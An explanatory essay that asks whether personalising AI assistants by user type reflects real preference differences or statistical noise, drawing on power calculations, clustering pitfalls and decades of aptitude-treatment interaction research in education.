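# Does Conditioning an AI Assistant on User Types Track Real Differences or Noise?

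## What it means to condition an assistant on the type of user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a typed request (the prompt). Early assistants answered everybody in much the same way, but developers increasingly make the answer depend on who is asking as well as what they ask. The assistant receives or infers a profile, which is any information about the user, such as an age, a job title, a summary paragraph or a store of past chats. It may use the profile to assign the user a type, which can be a category (novice, pensioner) or a position on a trait (rather extraverted, fond of short answers). Conditioning means making the assistant's behaviour depend on the profile, whereas a uniform policy treats everybody the same way. Conditioning can help if the differences between users are real and the profile captures them.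 If the apparent differences come only from small samples and unreliable judgements, the assistant is adapting to noise.

The most familiar way to group users is by expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an assistant that answers questions about a business data platform. The researchers instructed it to give novices basic explanations, little jargon and step-by-step directions, to be succinct and more technical with experts, and to strike a balance for people in between. Platform users then took two short timed exams, one with the conditioned assistant and one with the ordinary version, and the researchers analysed the results of 13 of them. On questions where they consulted the assistant, novices' average score rose from 49.2 to 56.0 percent and experts' from 68.3 to 74.2, while intermediates' fell from 56.3 to 51.3.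 Each group had only four or five people, so a few answers could produce any of these shifts.

In ratings given during the exam, non-experts said the ordinary assistant suited their level better. But when four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without time pressure, they picked the novice-style answer as the better fit for their expertise 85.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to time pressure, since longer answers take longer to read. If so, novices prefer step-by-step answers when they have time to read them, and an assistant that knows only the user's type will sometimes choose the wrong style.

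### The forms conditioning takes

The simplest way to condition an assistant on a type of user is to add a line of text to the prompt. One template in *TriAlign* (2026) reads "Please answer the question for the following user profile" and then names a social group. Researchers also use demographic text to simulate users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) describes persona prompting as having a model decide which response a person of a given race, gender, age or profession would prefer.

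Commercial products lean more on what the user has said before. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as email, and it can keep a running summary of the user. It looks for relevant items when they are likely to improve a reply. A user who once mentioned liking Thai food may find that this colours a later suggestion for lunch, in the example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*

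Other forms store the user as numbers, and these depend on a particular kind of data. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives every response a score, r, so that the responses people chose tend to score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

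When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 percent. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices, so where people disagree, its scores can only reflect a compromise or the majority's preference.

To condition the reward model, developers let the score depend on the user as well as on the prompt and the response. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, set out a common way to do it. The model represents each response as a long list of numbers and learns a few directions in that space that all users share. One direction might turn out to reward brevity, another warmth. Each user gets a weight on each direction, and the list of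 weights, w_u, serves as a learned user embedding, a numerical portrait fitted to that person's choices. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first term, w̄, is shared by the whole population, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. If every δ_u is zero, everyone has the same reward model. Much of the dispute about personalisation is over whether the fitted δ's contain anything besides noise.

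One person rarely provides enough choices to fit a model of their preferences. According to Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, the usual remedy is to borrow data from similar users, which reintroduces user types even when the aim is to serve individuals. Some reward models in the survey take a group label as input, such as an identifier for a Reddit user group. In other systems, a language model reads a user's past choices and writes a persona from them, so pairwise data can also end up as a paragraph in a prompt. A conditioned reward model doesn't require a separately trained assistant for each user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), one shared model drafts several candidate answers, and a user-specific score determines which one is used.

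### Obeying a request is something else

Nobody disputes that an assistant should keep its answers short when a user asks it to, and doing so requires no theory of user types. The dispute is about adjustments the user didn't ask for. The April version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, separates the two cases. Models should honour user requests unless these conflict with higher-ranking instructions. They can also depart from a weaker class of defaults, called guidelines, without any request, based on "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". ChatGPT's settings make a similar distinction. Custom instructions are direct guidance from the user, while memory can use information that builds up across conversations.

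The line between using what a user said and conditioning on their type is sometimes blurred. Remembering that a user said they like Thai food goes only slightly beyond their words. Inferring that a user wants jargon and no examples because they work in engineering goes much further, and it depends on a claim about engineers.

### Main effects, interactions and crossovers

Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles and serves equal numbers of novices and experts. The scores below are invented average satisfaction ratings out of 5.

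An interaction in which one style is best for both types:

| | Brief | Step-by-step | Gain from step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3.0 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| Experts | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |

A crossover interaction:

| | Brief | Step-by-step | Gain from step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3.0 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| Experts | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the other. In the upper table, step-by-step answers average 4.2 and brief ones 3.4, so style has a main effect of 0.8. User type also has a main effect, since experts average 3.9 and novices 3.7, but that difference doesn't help in choosing a style. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a high-risk group does not necessarily respond differently to treatment.

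Both tables show an interaction, meaning that the effect of answer style depends on the type of user. In the upper table, novices gain 1.4 from step-by-step answers and experts only 0.2, but since both gain, everyone should get step-by-step answers. An assistant that gave brief answers to experts and step-by-step answers to novices would average 4.1, slightly worse than the 4.2 from giving everyone step-by-step answers. It would still look like a success if compared only with giving everyone brief answers, which averages 3.4.

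In the lower table, the best style changes with the user, which is called a crossover or disordinal interaction. Matching now averages 4.3, while the best uniform policy, step-by-step for all, averages 4.0. This gain of 0.3 disappears if the assistant misclassifies 30 percent of each type. If nine users in ten are novices, perfect matching gains only 0.06, because few people need the other style, and a 5 percent error rate is enough to eliminate that gain. Such lopsided populations are realistic. In *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), a language model labeled the users in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, classifying 63.9 percent as novices and fewer than 7 percent as proficient or expert.

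The results of a laptop-shopping experiment look much like the upper table. In *I don't know anything about laptops!*, Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 251 people to versions of a scripted shopping chatbot. One version gave only technical specifications, and the fullest added performance labels and plain explanations. Novices rated their agreement that they had learned something at 2.86 out of 5 with the bare version and 3.97 with the fullest. Experts' ratings were 2.87 and 3.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schott and colleagues recommend the fullest version as the default for everyone.

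However, the two groups' ratings of whether the amount of information was right rose by similar amounts. The novices' average rose by 0.81 and the experts' by 0.70. The novices' rise was significant and the experts' differences were not, but this doesn't show that the two groups responded differently.

### Four claims that can fail separately

Whether conditioning tracks real differences is really four questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

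1. People differ stably. Someone who prefers brief answers this week will still prefer them next month, on similar questions.
2. The profile predicts the difference. What the assistant knows about the user says something about which answers that user will prefer.
3. The difference changes which response is best. There is a crossover, and not merely a style that helps some people more than others.
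4. Acting on the difference beats the best uniform policy, after counting misclassified users and any added cost.

Users' tastes could be stable yet unrelated to age or job title. A profile could accurately predict how much each user will like explanations even if explanations are the best choice for all of them. And when the best choice does differ by type, an assistant can fail to use that difference because it cannot tell the types apart. In the exam study by Li and colleagues, novices tended to repeat the wording of the exam questions, so their queries were longer and contained more jargon than the experts'. The researchers had fixed each participant's level in advance, but an assistant that inferred it from the queries could have mistaken novices for experts and given them the terse answers.

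Many researchers nonetheless expect all four claims to hold, partly because people disagree about open-ended answers and a single reward model discards that disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of human judgements about AI harm, models fitted to individual annotators consistently did better than models fitted to averaged ratings. Some of that advantage may come from learning how harshly each person rates, which would not change which response they prefer. For expertise, educational psychology predicts a crossover through the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders people who already know the subject.

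Direct tests of conditioned assistants have often favoured conditioning, too. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students asked 1,270 questions and rated two answers to each, one written for their stated level of expertise and one with no such instruction, without knowing which was which. Average satisfaction was 4.36 for the conditioned answers and 3.71 for the others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that conditioning on the few values relevant to a question worked better than no personalisation, demographic prompts or prompts containing the user's full value profile. Weak results elsewhere may also reflect the limits of current reward models. The best one scored 75.94 percent on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well these models distinguish personalised preferences, so better models might find differences that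 current ones miss.

Doubters first reply that Park and colleagues compared conditioned answers only with unconditioned ones, never with a single well-chosen style for everybody. Students rated themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so writing every answer for novices might have produced a good part of the gain. The Copilot data also support this objection. Palta and colleagues found that answers at a proficient or expert level went with higher satisfaction whatever the user's own level. That evidence is correlational, however, and a language model estimated the satisfaction scores. Users also wrote more when the assistant's level was close to their own, which is some evidence for matching answers to the user's level.

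Profiles and user embeddings may also carry little information. When Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 1,000 different personas, a single response won a majority of the "votes" on close to 90 percent of prompts, which suggests that demographic text barely changes such a model's choices. Eldagla and colleagues fitted user-specific weights to two large collections of real people's choices and found no reliable improvement in predicting choices the model had not seen, although the same method recovered individual preferences they had planted artificially. The method could still have missed a signal that was weaker or encoded differently.

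Education researchers have looked for the same pattern for about sixty years, under the name aptitude-treatment interaction, and their findings often failed to replicate. Bi and colleagues caution that small groups are hard to estimate and can appear by chance, and that a clustering algorithm will divide a population into groups even when no real groups exist.

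## Why interactions are hard to detect and easy to imagine

A study of two answer styles and two types of user measures which style is better overall much more precisely than how the styles' effects differ between the types. Researchers can therefore miss a real interaction even when their study is large enough to show which style is better. They can also find interactions that don't exist, because a profile offers so many ways to divide people up. Both problems are statistical and apply as much to studies of drugs and teaching methods as to studies of AI assistants.

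### Four small groups instead of two large ones

Suppose researchers give brief answers to a random half of N people and step-by-step answers to the other half, and each person gives one satisfaction rating. It helps to measure the ratings in standard deviations, so that the ratings within each group have a spread of 1. An average of n such ratings has a variance of 1/n, and when researchers subtract one average from another, the variances add up. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of the total. For the main effect of style, with N/2 people in each arm, it comes to

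√(2/N + 2/N) = 2/√N

Now suppose half of the people in each arm are novices and half are experts. The interaction is the novices' gain from step-by-step answers minus the experts' gain, so the calculation uses four averages, each based on only N/4 people:

√(4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N) = 4/√N

The standard error has doubled. It shrinks with the square root of N, so bringing it back to its original size takes four times as many people.

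Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A result is usually called statistically significant if the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. For a study to have 80 percent power, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. For a main effect of 0.2, that means 2/√N = 0.2/2.8, so N is 784. An interaction of 0.2 requires 3,136 people. An interaction of 0.1, which could mean that novices gain 0.25 and experts 0.15, requires about 12,500.

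The statistician Andrew Gelman made this comparison well known. His 2018 post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, combines the doubled standard error with the assumption that an interaction is typically half as large as the main effect. Each multiplies the required sample size by four. After readers questioned the assumption, Gelman worked through the alternatives in a 2023 post with the same title. If a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30 it is 4, and with effects of 0 and 40 the interaction is no harder to detect than the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a later guide to such calculations, also ties the expected size of an interaction to its shape, and distinguishes 12 types.

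Most studies of conditioned assistants are far smaller than this. The laptop-shopping experiment by Schott and colleagues had 251 participants. Even with two versions of the chatbot and equal numbers of novices and experts, it would have 80 percent power only if the effects differed by about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, pass on a recommendation of about 100 people per treatment, which they note is more than almost any psychotherapy study had. With two treatments and two equal types, that is enough to detect an interaction of about 0.8 standard deviations with the same power.

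Researchers need fewer people if each person rates both styles, as Park and colleagues' 40 students did. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5 and people of the same type respond alike, detecting an interaction of 0.2 requires 784 people instead of 3,136. The interaction still requires four times as many people as a main effect of the same size. A company with millions of users can collect enough ratings with either design, but it rarely knows for certain which users are experts.

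### Mislabelled users and users in the middle

Suppose the assistant identifies novices and experts correctly 80 percent of the time, and the two types are equally common. The people it labels novices are then 80 percent novices and 20 percent experts, and the people it labels experts are the reverse. If the true difference in effects is δ, the difference between the labelled groups is

0.8δ − 0.2δ = 0.6δ

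The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. The main effect is unaffected because estimating it doesn't require knowing each user's type.

| Effect to detect with 80 percent power | People needed, all labels correct | People needed, 80 percent of labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 0.2 | 784 | 784 |
| Interaction of 0.2 | 3,136 | about 8,700 |
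| Interaction of 0.1 | about 12,500 | about 34,800 |

Unequal groups make the problem much worse. If only one user in ten is an expert and the labels are still 80 percent accurate for each type, most of the people labelled experts are novices, because novices far outnumber experts. The observed difference falls to 0.28 of its true size, and detecting an interaction of 0.2 requires more than 50,000 people. Label noise also favours sceptics, because a small difference between labelled groups may reflect poor labels rather than a small true difference.

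Many traits are continuous, and most people are somewhere in the middle. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, showed how much this matters by simulating experiments and field studies with the same true interaction, the same amount of noise and 100 observations each. Both interacting variables took only their extreme values in the experiments, and followed a bell curve between those extremes in the field studies. The experiments detected the interaction 74 percent of the time and the field studies 9 percent. McClelland and Judd also examined a real survey of 1,646 adolescents, used to test whether protective factors weaken the link between risk factors and problem behaviour. The survey could estimate that interaction no more precisely than an ideally designed study of 65 people.

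Developers of assistants have an advantage over survey researchers because they can assign answer styles at random and make them as different as they like. Only the user's trait then clusters near the middle of its range. With the spread that McClelland and Judd simulated, this raises the required sample about fourfold, compared with nineteenfold when both variables cluster. Recruiting only clear novices and clear experts would avoid this increase, but the results would then exaggerate how much conditioning can help the many users in between.

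### How identical users come to look different

So far the problem has been real differences that go undetected. The opposite error is easy to produce as well. Imagine 1,000 users with exactly the same taste, each of whom chooses style A over style B with probability 0.6 every time. The assistant records 20 choices from each. By the binomial formula, the chance that a user picks B more often than A is

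P(9 or fewer A choices out of 20) ≈ 0.13

About 128 users will therefore look as though they prefer B, and another 117 will have chosen A and B equally often. About 126 will have chosen A at least 15 times and may look as though they strongly prefer it. A developer who plotted these counts would see a wide range of apparent tastes, but all of this heterogeneity would be spurious.

An assistant that personalised by giving each user their apparent favourite, with A for ties, would match about 62 percent of the recorded choices, compared with 60 percent for giving everyone A. On new choices it would match only about 57 percent, worse than giving everyone A, because it would give B to 128 people who still choose A 60 percent of the time.

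Longer histories help. With 100 choices per user, fewer than 2 percent would appear to prefer B. Another remedy is partial pooling, which Bi and colleagues describe as combining each person's data with the estimated distribution for the whole population. A person's estimate stays closer to the average when their history is shorter or noisier, and when true preferences vary less between people. Suppose users' true probabilities of choosing A follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.6. If its standard deviation is 0.2, someone who chose A 9 times out of 20 has an estimated probability of 0.48, and the assistant should switch to B. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the estimate is 0.57, and the assistant should switch only for a user who never chose A in 20 attempts.

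Bi and colleagues also cite comparisons of methods for estimating how treatment effects vary. When the true variation was limited, flexible models produced differences that weren't real, and methods that shrank their estimates toward a common effect did better.

Medicine has a well-known version of the identical-users problem. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, objects to the habit of sorting patients into "responders" and "non-responders" after a single trial. In Senn's example, 60 percent of people with a tension headache are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50 percent on a placebo. The trial would give the same result whether the drug worked for everyone 60 percent of the time or for 60 percent of people every time, but only in the second case would there be a type of patient to look for.

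Senn also describes a trial that gave 71 patients two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher one. The remaining eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense as a stable trait. Most likely, the same person's response varies from one occasion to the next. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers might easily have concluded that these eight were a special type of patient.

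Senn's remedy is to test the same treatments on the same person repeatedly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to represent diverse preferences in AI, recommends repeated observations for the similar reason that they separate disagreement between people from change within a person. How consistently people judge AI responses is an empirical question, and the 0.6 in the example is only an assumption.

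### Searching a profile for differences

A profile may contain someone's age, gender, country, education, job, expertise and scores on several personality traits. If none of these affects which style the person prefers, a test of each still has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Testing several aspects of style creates more chances for false positives. Suppose a company checks 100 combinations of profile attribute and style at the 5 percent significance threshold. If 10 of them involve real interactions and the company has 10 percent power to detect each one, it should expect to find one real interaction and four or five false ones. A stricter threshold reduces the false positives but requires more data. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this raises the sample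 needed to detect an interaction of 0.2 from 3,136 to about 6,000.

Researchers can have this problem without running all the tests, if they choose which interaction to report after looking at the data. Gelman calls interactions an "escape valve" for studies whose main effect fails to appear. His example is a claim that the size of men's arms affects their political attitudes once the analysis takes their parents' socioeconomic status into account. Researchers working with user profiles nearly always have another attribute to try.

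Even when a significant interaction is real, a small study will usually exaggerate it. The study of 784 people has 80 percent power to detect a main effect of 0.2. If the true interaction is 0.1, Gelman calculates that such a study has only about 10 percent power to detect it. The standard error of the interaction is 4/√784, or 0.14, so an estimate must reach 0.28 to be significant. Significant estimates in the right direction average about 0.35, three and a half times the true value, and a few percent of significant results point in the wrong direction. A team that builds a conditioned assistant on such an estimate will probably find a smaller effect in its next experiment, even though the interaction exists.

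Gelman advises researchers to stop expecting statistically significant interactions from studies barely large enough to estimate a main effect, and to accept a good deal of uncertainty about how effects vary. He doesn't conclude that they should ignore interactions or assume they are zero.

### Types that come from the clustering algorithm

Instead of testing attributes one at a time, developers can use a clustering algorithm to group similar people. Nobody has to think of the user types in advance, but Bi and colleagues warn that the algorithm produces types even when the population has none.

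An ordinary test can't settle the matter. If we draw 100 people from a single bell curve and divide them at the middle, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. That difference will be overwhelmingly significant on a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. But the t-test is valid only if someone defined the groups before seeing the data, and here the dividing line guarantees the difference.

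Gao, Bien and Witten showed the same thing with a real clustering method in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020). They generated 100 observations of pure noise and used the method to divide them into three clusters. Across 2,000 such data sets, a conventional test for differences between clusters produced far too many significant results.

Gao and colleagues tried splitting the sample. They formed clusters from one part of the data, assigned the remaining observations to the nearest cluster, and tested for differences between the clusters using only those observations. The false positives persisted because the assignment used the same measurements as the test. Their solution is to calculate how large a difference to expect among data sets that would have produced the same clusters. For user preferences, a more direct check is to group people by some of their choices and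 test for differences in the rest. In the identical-users example, the 128 apparent fans of B would choose A in about 60 percent of those remaining choices.

An algorithm can find the wrong groups even when the data contain real ones. In an example from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), the data contain two true groups, but the researchers set k-means, a common clustering algorithm, to find three, and it splits one of the true groups in two.

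A very large sample does not solve the problem either, as a dispute over personality types shows. *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Gerlach, Farb and colleagues, 2018) analysed questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. The usual criteria suggested 13 clusters, according to *On “New” Personality Types*, a summary by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). Because clustering tends to produce spurious groups, Gerlach and colleagues compared each cluster with randomised data and kept only four.

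Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in a commentary on that paper, applied the same procedure to artificial data from a population with a single, lopsided peak and no clusters. The best-fitting model had seven components, and three of them passed the test for a "meaningful" cluster. The method describes a population as a sum of symmetrical bell curves, so it needs several to fit a lopsided shape. Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much this affected the original four types, and they consider it an open question whether personality comes in types. Gerlach and colleagues, in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), defended their findings against other critics but shared those critics' concern about using the types prematurely in personality assessment.

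Work on AI preferences often assumes that types exist. The theory in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) assumes a minimum gap between the preferences of any two users from different clusters. There is no such gap if tastes vary continuously. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) clusters 30 users using 50 pieces of feedback from each, and measures success by how compact and well separated the clusters are. Its method learns the clusters and their preferences together, because estimates for individuals are unreliable with so little data. Sharing information this way is sensible, but such clusters are weak evidence that the users came in distinct types. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) raises the same doubt about reward models for groups, and proposes a method that doesn't need groups.

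Clusters can still be useful without being natural kinds, just as clothing sizes are useful although bodies vary continuously. The value of such clusters depends on whether they predict new choices.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Some interactions are real in the data but disappear when researchers measure the outcome on a different scale. Suppose step-by-step answers raise the share of novices who complete a task from 50 to 80 percent, and the share of experts from 80 to 94 percent. Novices gain 30 percentage points and experts gain 14. But the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, rise from 1 to 4 for novices and from 4 to about 16 for experts. Both roughly quadruple, so there is almost no interaction on a log-odds scale.

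This matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry formula converts differences in score into probabilities along the same kind of curve. One extra point raises an evenly matched response's chance of being preferred from 50 to 73 percent, but if the response is already two points ahead, the same point raises its chance only from 88 to 95 percent. Two types of user can therefore show different percentage-point gains even when the reward model gives both the same gain in score.

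A crossover survives such changes. If novices do better with step-by-step answers and experts do better with brief ones, both facts hold on any scale that keeps values in the same order. (Average ratings are a small exception, because stretching part of the scale before averaging can reverse a close comparison if the ratings have differently shaped distributions.) Some other interactions also survive. In the earlier invented example where step-by-step answers suited everyone, experts' scores rose from 3.8 to 4.0 and novices' from 3.0 to 4.4. The experts' increase falls within the range of the novices' increase, so no stretching of the scale can make the two increases equal.

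The limits of a scale can also create an interaction. *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions* (Preacher and Sterba, 2019) discusses floor and ceiling effects, where a test cannot distinguish among people at the bottom or the top. If experts already rate brief answers at nearly 5 out of 5, their ratings can't rise much even if they like another style more, so that style will seem to help only novices.

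Researchers can also miss a crossover because they studied too narrow a range of people. Smith and Sechrest describe two therapies that work equally well when the therapist has two years of experience, while one works better at four years. Extending the trend back to zero years suggests that the other therapy would work better there. Similarly, a study of beginners and intermediates might find that all of them prefer explanations and miss the experts who don't.

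### What a failure to find an interaction can rule out

Defenders of conditioning can fairly reply that this arithmetic also weakens negative results. A study with 10 percent power will miss a real interaction nine times out of ten, so failing to find one is hardly any evidence that none exists. Preacher and Sterba think low power very likely accounts for part of the apparent scarcity of aptitude-treatment interactions. They point out that researchers often plan a study around its main effect, look for interactions afterwards, find none and conclude that the treatment works equally well for everyone.

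An underpowered study can still limit the plausible size of an effect through its confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the study of 784 people estimated the interaction at exactly zero, the 95 percent interval would run from −0.28 to 0.28. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 would remain possible, but a difference of 0.5 would not fit the data.

Failing to find an interaction is stronger evidence against conditioning when one style is clearly better overall than when the styles are about equally good. Suppose step-by-step answers are better by 0.2 on average, and the estimate is the same for both types. The interval for each type then runs from just above zero to 0.4. The study can't show that novices and experts benefit equally, but it gives some evidence that neither type would be better off with brief answers. If the main effect is zero, the same null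 result is compatible with a crossover in which each type does better by up to about 0.14 with its own style.

To argue that an interaction is too small to matter, researchers need to decide beforehand what range counts as small and then show that the whole interval lies within it. Preacher and Sterba use ±0.12 as an illustration. If the unit is standard deviations, a study with two equal types and perfect labels would need about 4,300 people to fit its interval within that range, even if its estimate were exactly zero.

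## Classroom experiments that matched teaching to the learner

Psychologists began searching for crossovers in the 1950s, mostly in schools and colleges and with far fewer people than the calculations above require. This was the start of research on aptitude-treatment interactions (ATIs), where "aptitude" includes personality and past experience as well as ability, and "treatment" includes teaching methods.

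### Cronbach's proposal

In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, a presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Cronbach (1957) argued that experimenters looked for the one method that worked best on average and treated differences between people as a nuisance. Psychologists who built tests measured those differences but took the method as given. Cronbach wanted a joint science that would find the best method for each kind of person.

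The argument rests on payoff lines. In the simplest case, a person with aptitude x who receives treatment A or B gets a result of

y_A = a_A + b_A·x or y_B = a_B + b_B·x

The lines cross where x = (a_A − a_B)/(b_B − b_A). If nearly everyone falls on the same side of that point, everyone should get the same treatment, even if the aptitude predicts results very well. Cronbach therefore thought a general intelligence test was probably the wrong tool for assigning pupils to academic or other courses, since it predicts success in all of them.

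Cronbach described a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some people watched a sound film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, while matched groups of the same age read the words of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was nearly the same, but scores on a mental test correlated 0.77 with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text.

If comprehension varied equally in the two groups, a person one standard deviation above average on the test would do 0.47 standard deviations better with the film, and a person one below would do 0.47 better with the text. Giving each person the better version would raise average comprehension by about 0.19 standard deviations compared with giving everyone the same one. The gain is this large only because the two versions work about equally well on average. If the text had been better by 0.47 on average, only people more than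 one standard deviation above average on the test would have done better with the film, and matching would have gained only about 0.04 over giving everyone the text.

Cronbach could not explain the film result and wanted it replicated. He also acknowledged in the address that his case "rests on the assumption that such aptitude-treatment interactions exist".

### An interaction that repeated, then wandered

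One of the better-supported ATIs of the next two decades concerned how students like to achieve. Some do well by meeting clear requirements and others by working independently. The California Psychological Inventory, a personality questionnaire, has a scale for each. *Research on Aptitudes* (Snow, 1976) reviewed the studies that used it.

In an experiment published in 1971, Domino picked students who scored high on independence and low on conformity, or the reverse. He randomly divided each type between two teaching styles in introductory psychology, with one instructor teaching two structured sections and two that encouraged independence. Independent students did better in the independent sections and conforming students in the structured ones, which is a true crossover. Because the experiment used extreme groups, the result exaggerates what matching could do for ordinary students.

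Peterson (1976) then found the same pattern among 94 high-school students. One teacher taught a two-week unit on alienation to four classes, each with a different combination of high or low structure and high or low student participation. Peterson trained the teacher with videotaped models and used classroom observations to confirm that the lessons differed as planned. When participation was low, independent students learned more with little structure, and conforming students learned more with a lot. However, each combination had only one class of about 24 students, so anything peculiar to a class could be mistaken for an effect of the teaching. Peterson also checked the predictions in seven other classes, whose teachers taught in their usual ways, and found that they held in some classes but not in others.

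The interaction held up less well over a longer period. Porteus (1976) followed 56 students at a private high school through year-long courses in economics and educational philosophy. One teacher taught both courses, each with a teacher-centred and a student-centred section. In economics, Domino's pattern was substantial only on the second of three tests. In philosophy, the pattern was faint on the first test, took a different form on the second and was absent by the third.

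Snow thought the teacher's behaviour might explain this. The teacher did not want to let students fail, so began to lead more of the discussion in the student-centred sections after the first test, and later gave evening help to economics students who needed it. These changes made the two treatments more alike. The explanation is plausible, though Snow admitted that it was "impressionistic". With 56 students, chance could also make an interaction appear on one test and not another.

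Peterson's data also contained a more complicated interaction. Neither ability nor anxiety alone affected which teaching worked best, but the two together did. Low structure with low participation was by far the best combination for able, calm students and for less able, anxious ones, and by far the worst for students who were high in both ability and anxiety or low in both. Porteus's first economics test showed a similar pattern, if student-centred teaching counts as equivalent to low structure and low participation.

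### Why Cronbach lost confidence

By 1975 Cronbach had become discouraged. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025), a review of researchers' mistakes in looking for such differences, quotes his progress report to the association: "Successive studies employing the same treatment variable find different interactions."

Cronbach suspected that the original programme had been too simple. The effect of structured teaching on conforming students might depend on their ability, and the influence of ability might depend on the subject or the school. Looking for such interactions, he wrote, leads into a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity". With ten characteristics of the learner and the setting, there are 10 ways for one characteristic to change the effect of a treatment, 45 ways for two to change it jointly and 120 for three. Each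 characteristic added to an interaction also quadruples the sample needed to detect an interaction of a given size, by the same arithmetic that applied to novices and experts.

Cronbach also warned in 1975 that "generalizations decay," so even a sound finding may stop being true as people and circumstances change. Empirical Education (2011), in a commentary on that paper, recommends recording how each place carries out a treatment and which conditions strengthen or weaken its effect. It adds that, because technology is developing quickly, any finding "may have a short shelf life". An interaction between users' expertise and one chatbot's answer styles might not hold for the next model.

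Cronbach and Snow's 1977 handbook was more positive about whether ATIs exist. According to Snow's summary while the book was in press, research had clearly established that ATIs exist and some findings were replicable, but few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching. Cronbach and Snow recommended testing the most plausible interactions in large, long studies in real schools and studying the mental processes behind them in the laboratory.

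The results may conflict simply because the studies were small, since small studies would disagree in much the same way if the interactions were constant or if there were none. Von Hippel and Schuetze report that in four large replication projects across psychology, economics and social science, only one in five published interactions replicated, compared with half of main effects. They also cite a review of 68 meta-analyses (analyses that pool the results of separate studies) of psychology replications, which found limited evidence that effects vary with time, situation or person. This is evidence against hidden conditions as the explanation, but perhaps not strong evidence, because effects in replication studies vary more when the average effect is larger, and a treatment that does nothing has little effect to vary.

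The way to tell these explanations apart is to work out how much disagreement error alone would cause. Von Hippel and Schuetze do this for 92 Texas teacher-training programmes. Judging by pupils' reading scores, the best and worst programmes seemed to differ from the average by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. But the variance of such estimates, V, has two parts:

V = τ² + σ²

Here τ² is the variance of the programmes' true effects and σ² is the variance from estimation error. The statistic Q, which measures the total disagreement between estimates, was 121, while error alone would have produced about 91. Real differences therefore accounted for about 1 − 91/121, or 25 percent, of the variance, and the true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.02. Seven of the 92 programmes differed significantly from the average before a correction for multiple testing. None did afterwards, although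 one came close.

### Learning styles

The most popular claim about matching is that people have learning styles, so a "visual learner" should get diagrams and a "verbal learner" should get words. A review published in 2004 described 71 schemes for classifying learners, and by 2008 schools could buy one learning-style test for about $5 a student.

In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) described the evidence that would justify matching teaching to learning style. Researchers would have to sort learners by style, randomly assign those within each style to one of at least two teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The method that produced the best scores for one style would then have to differ from the best method for another.

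This standard is demanding, and Pashler and colleagues concede that sorting people might be worthwhile without meeting it, if a method helps one group and makes no difference to the other. Snow likewise argued that interactions without a crossover can matter in practice, depending on costs. But Pashler and colleagues found no interactions of that kind in the learning-styles literature either.

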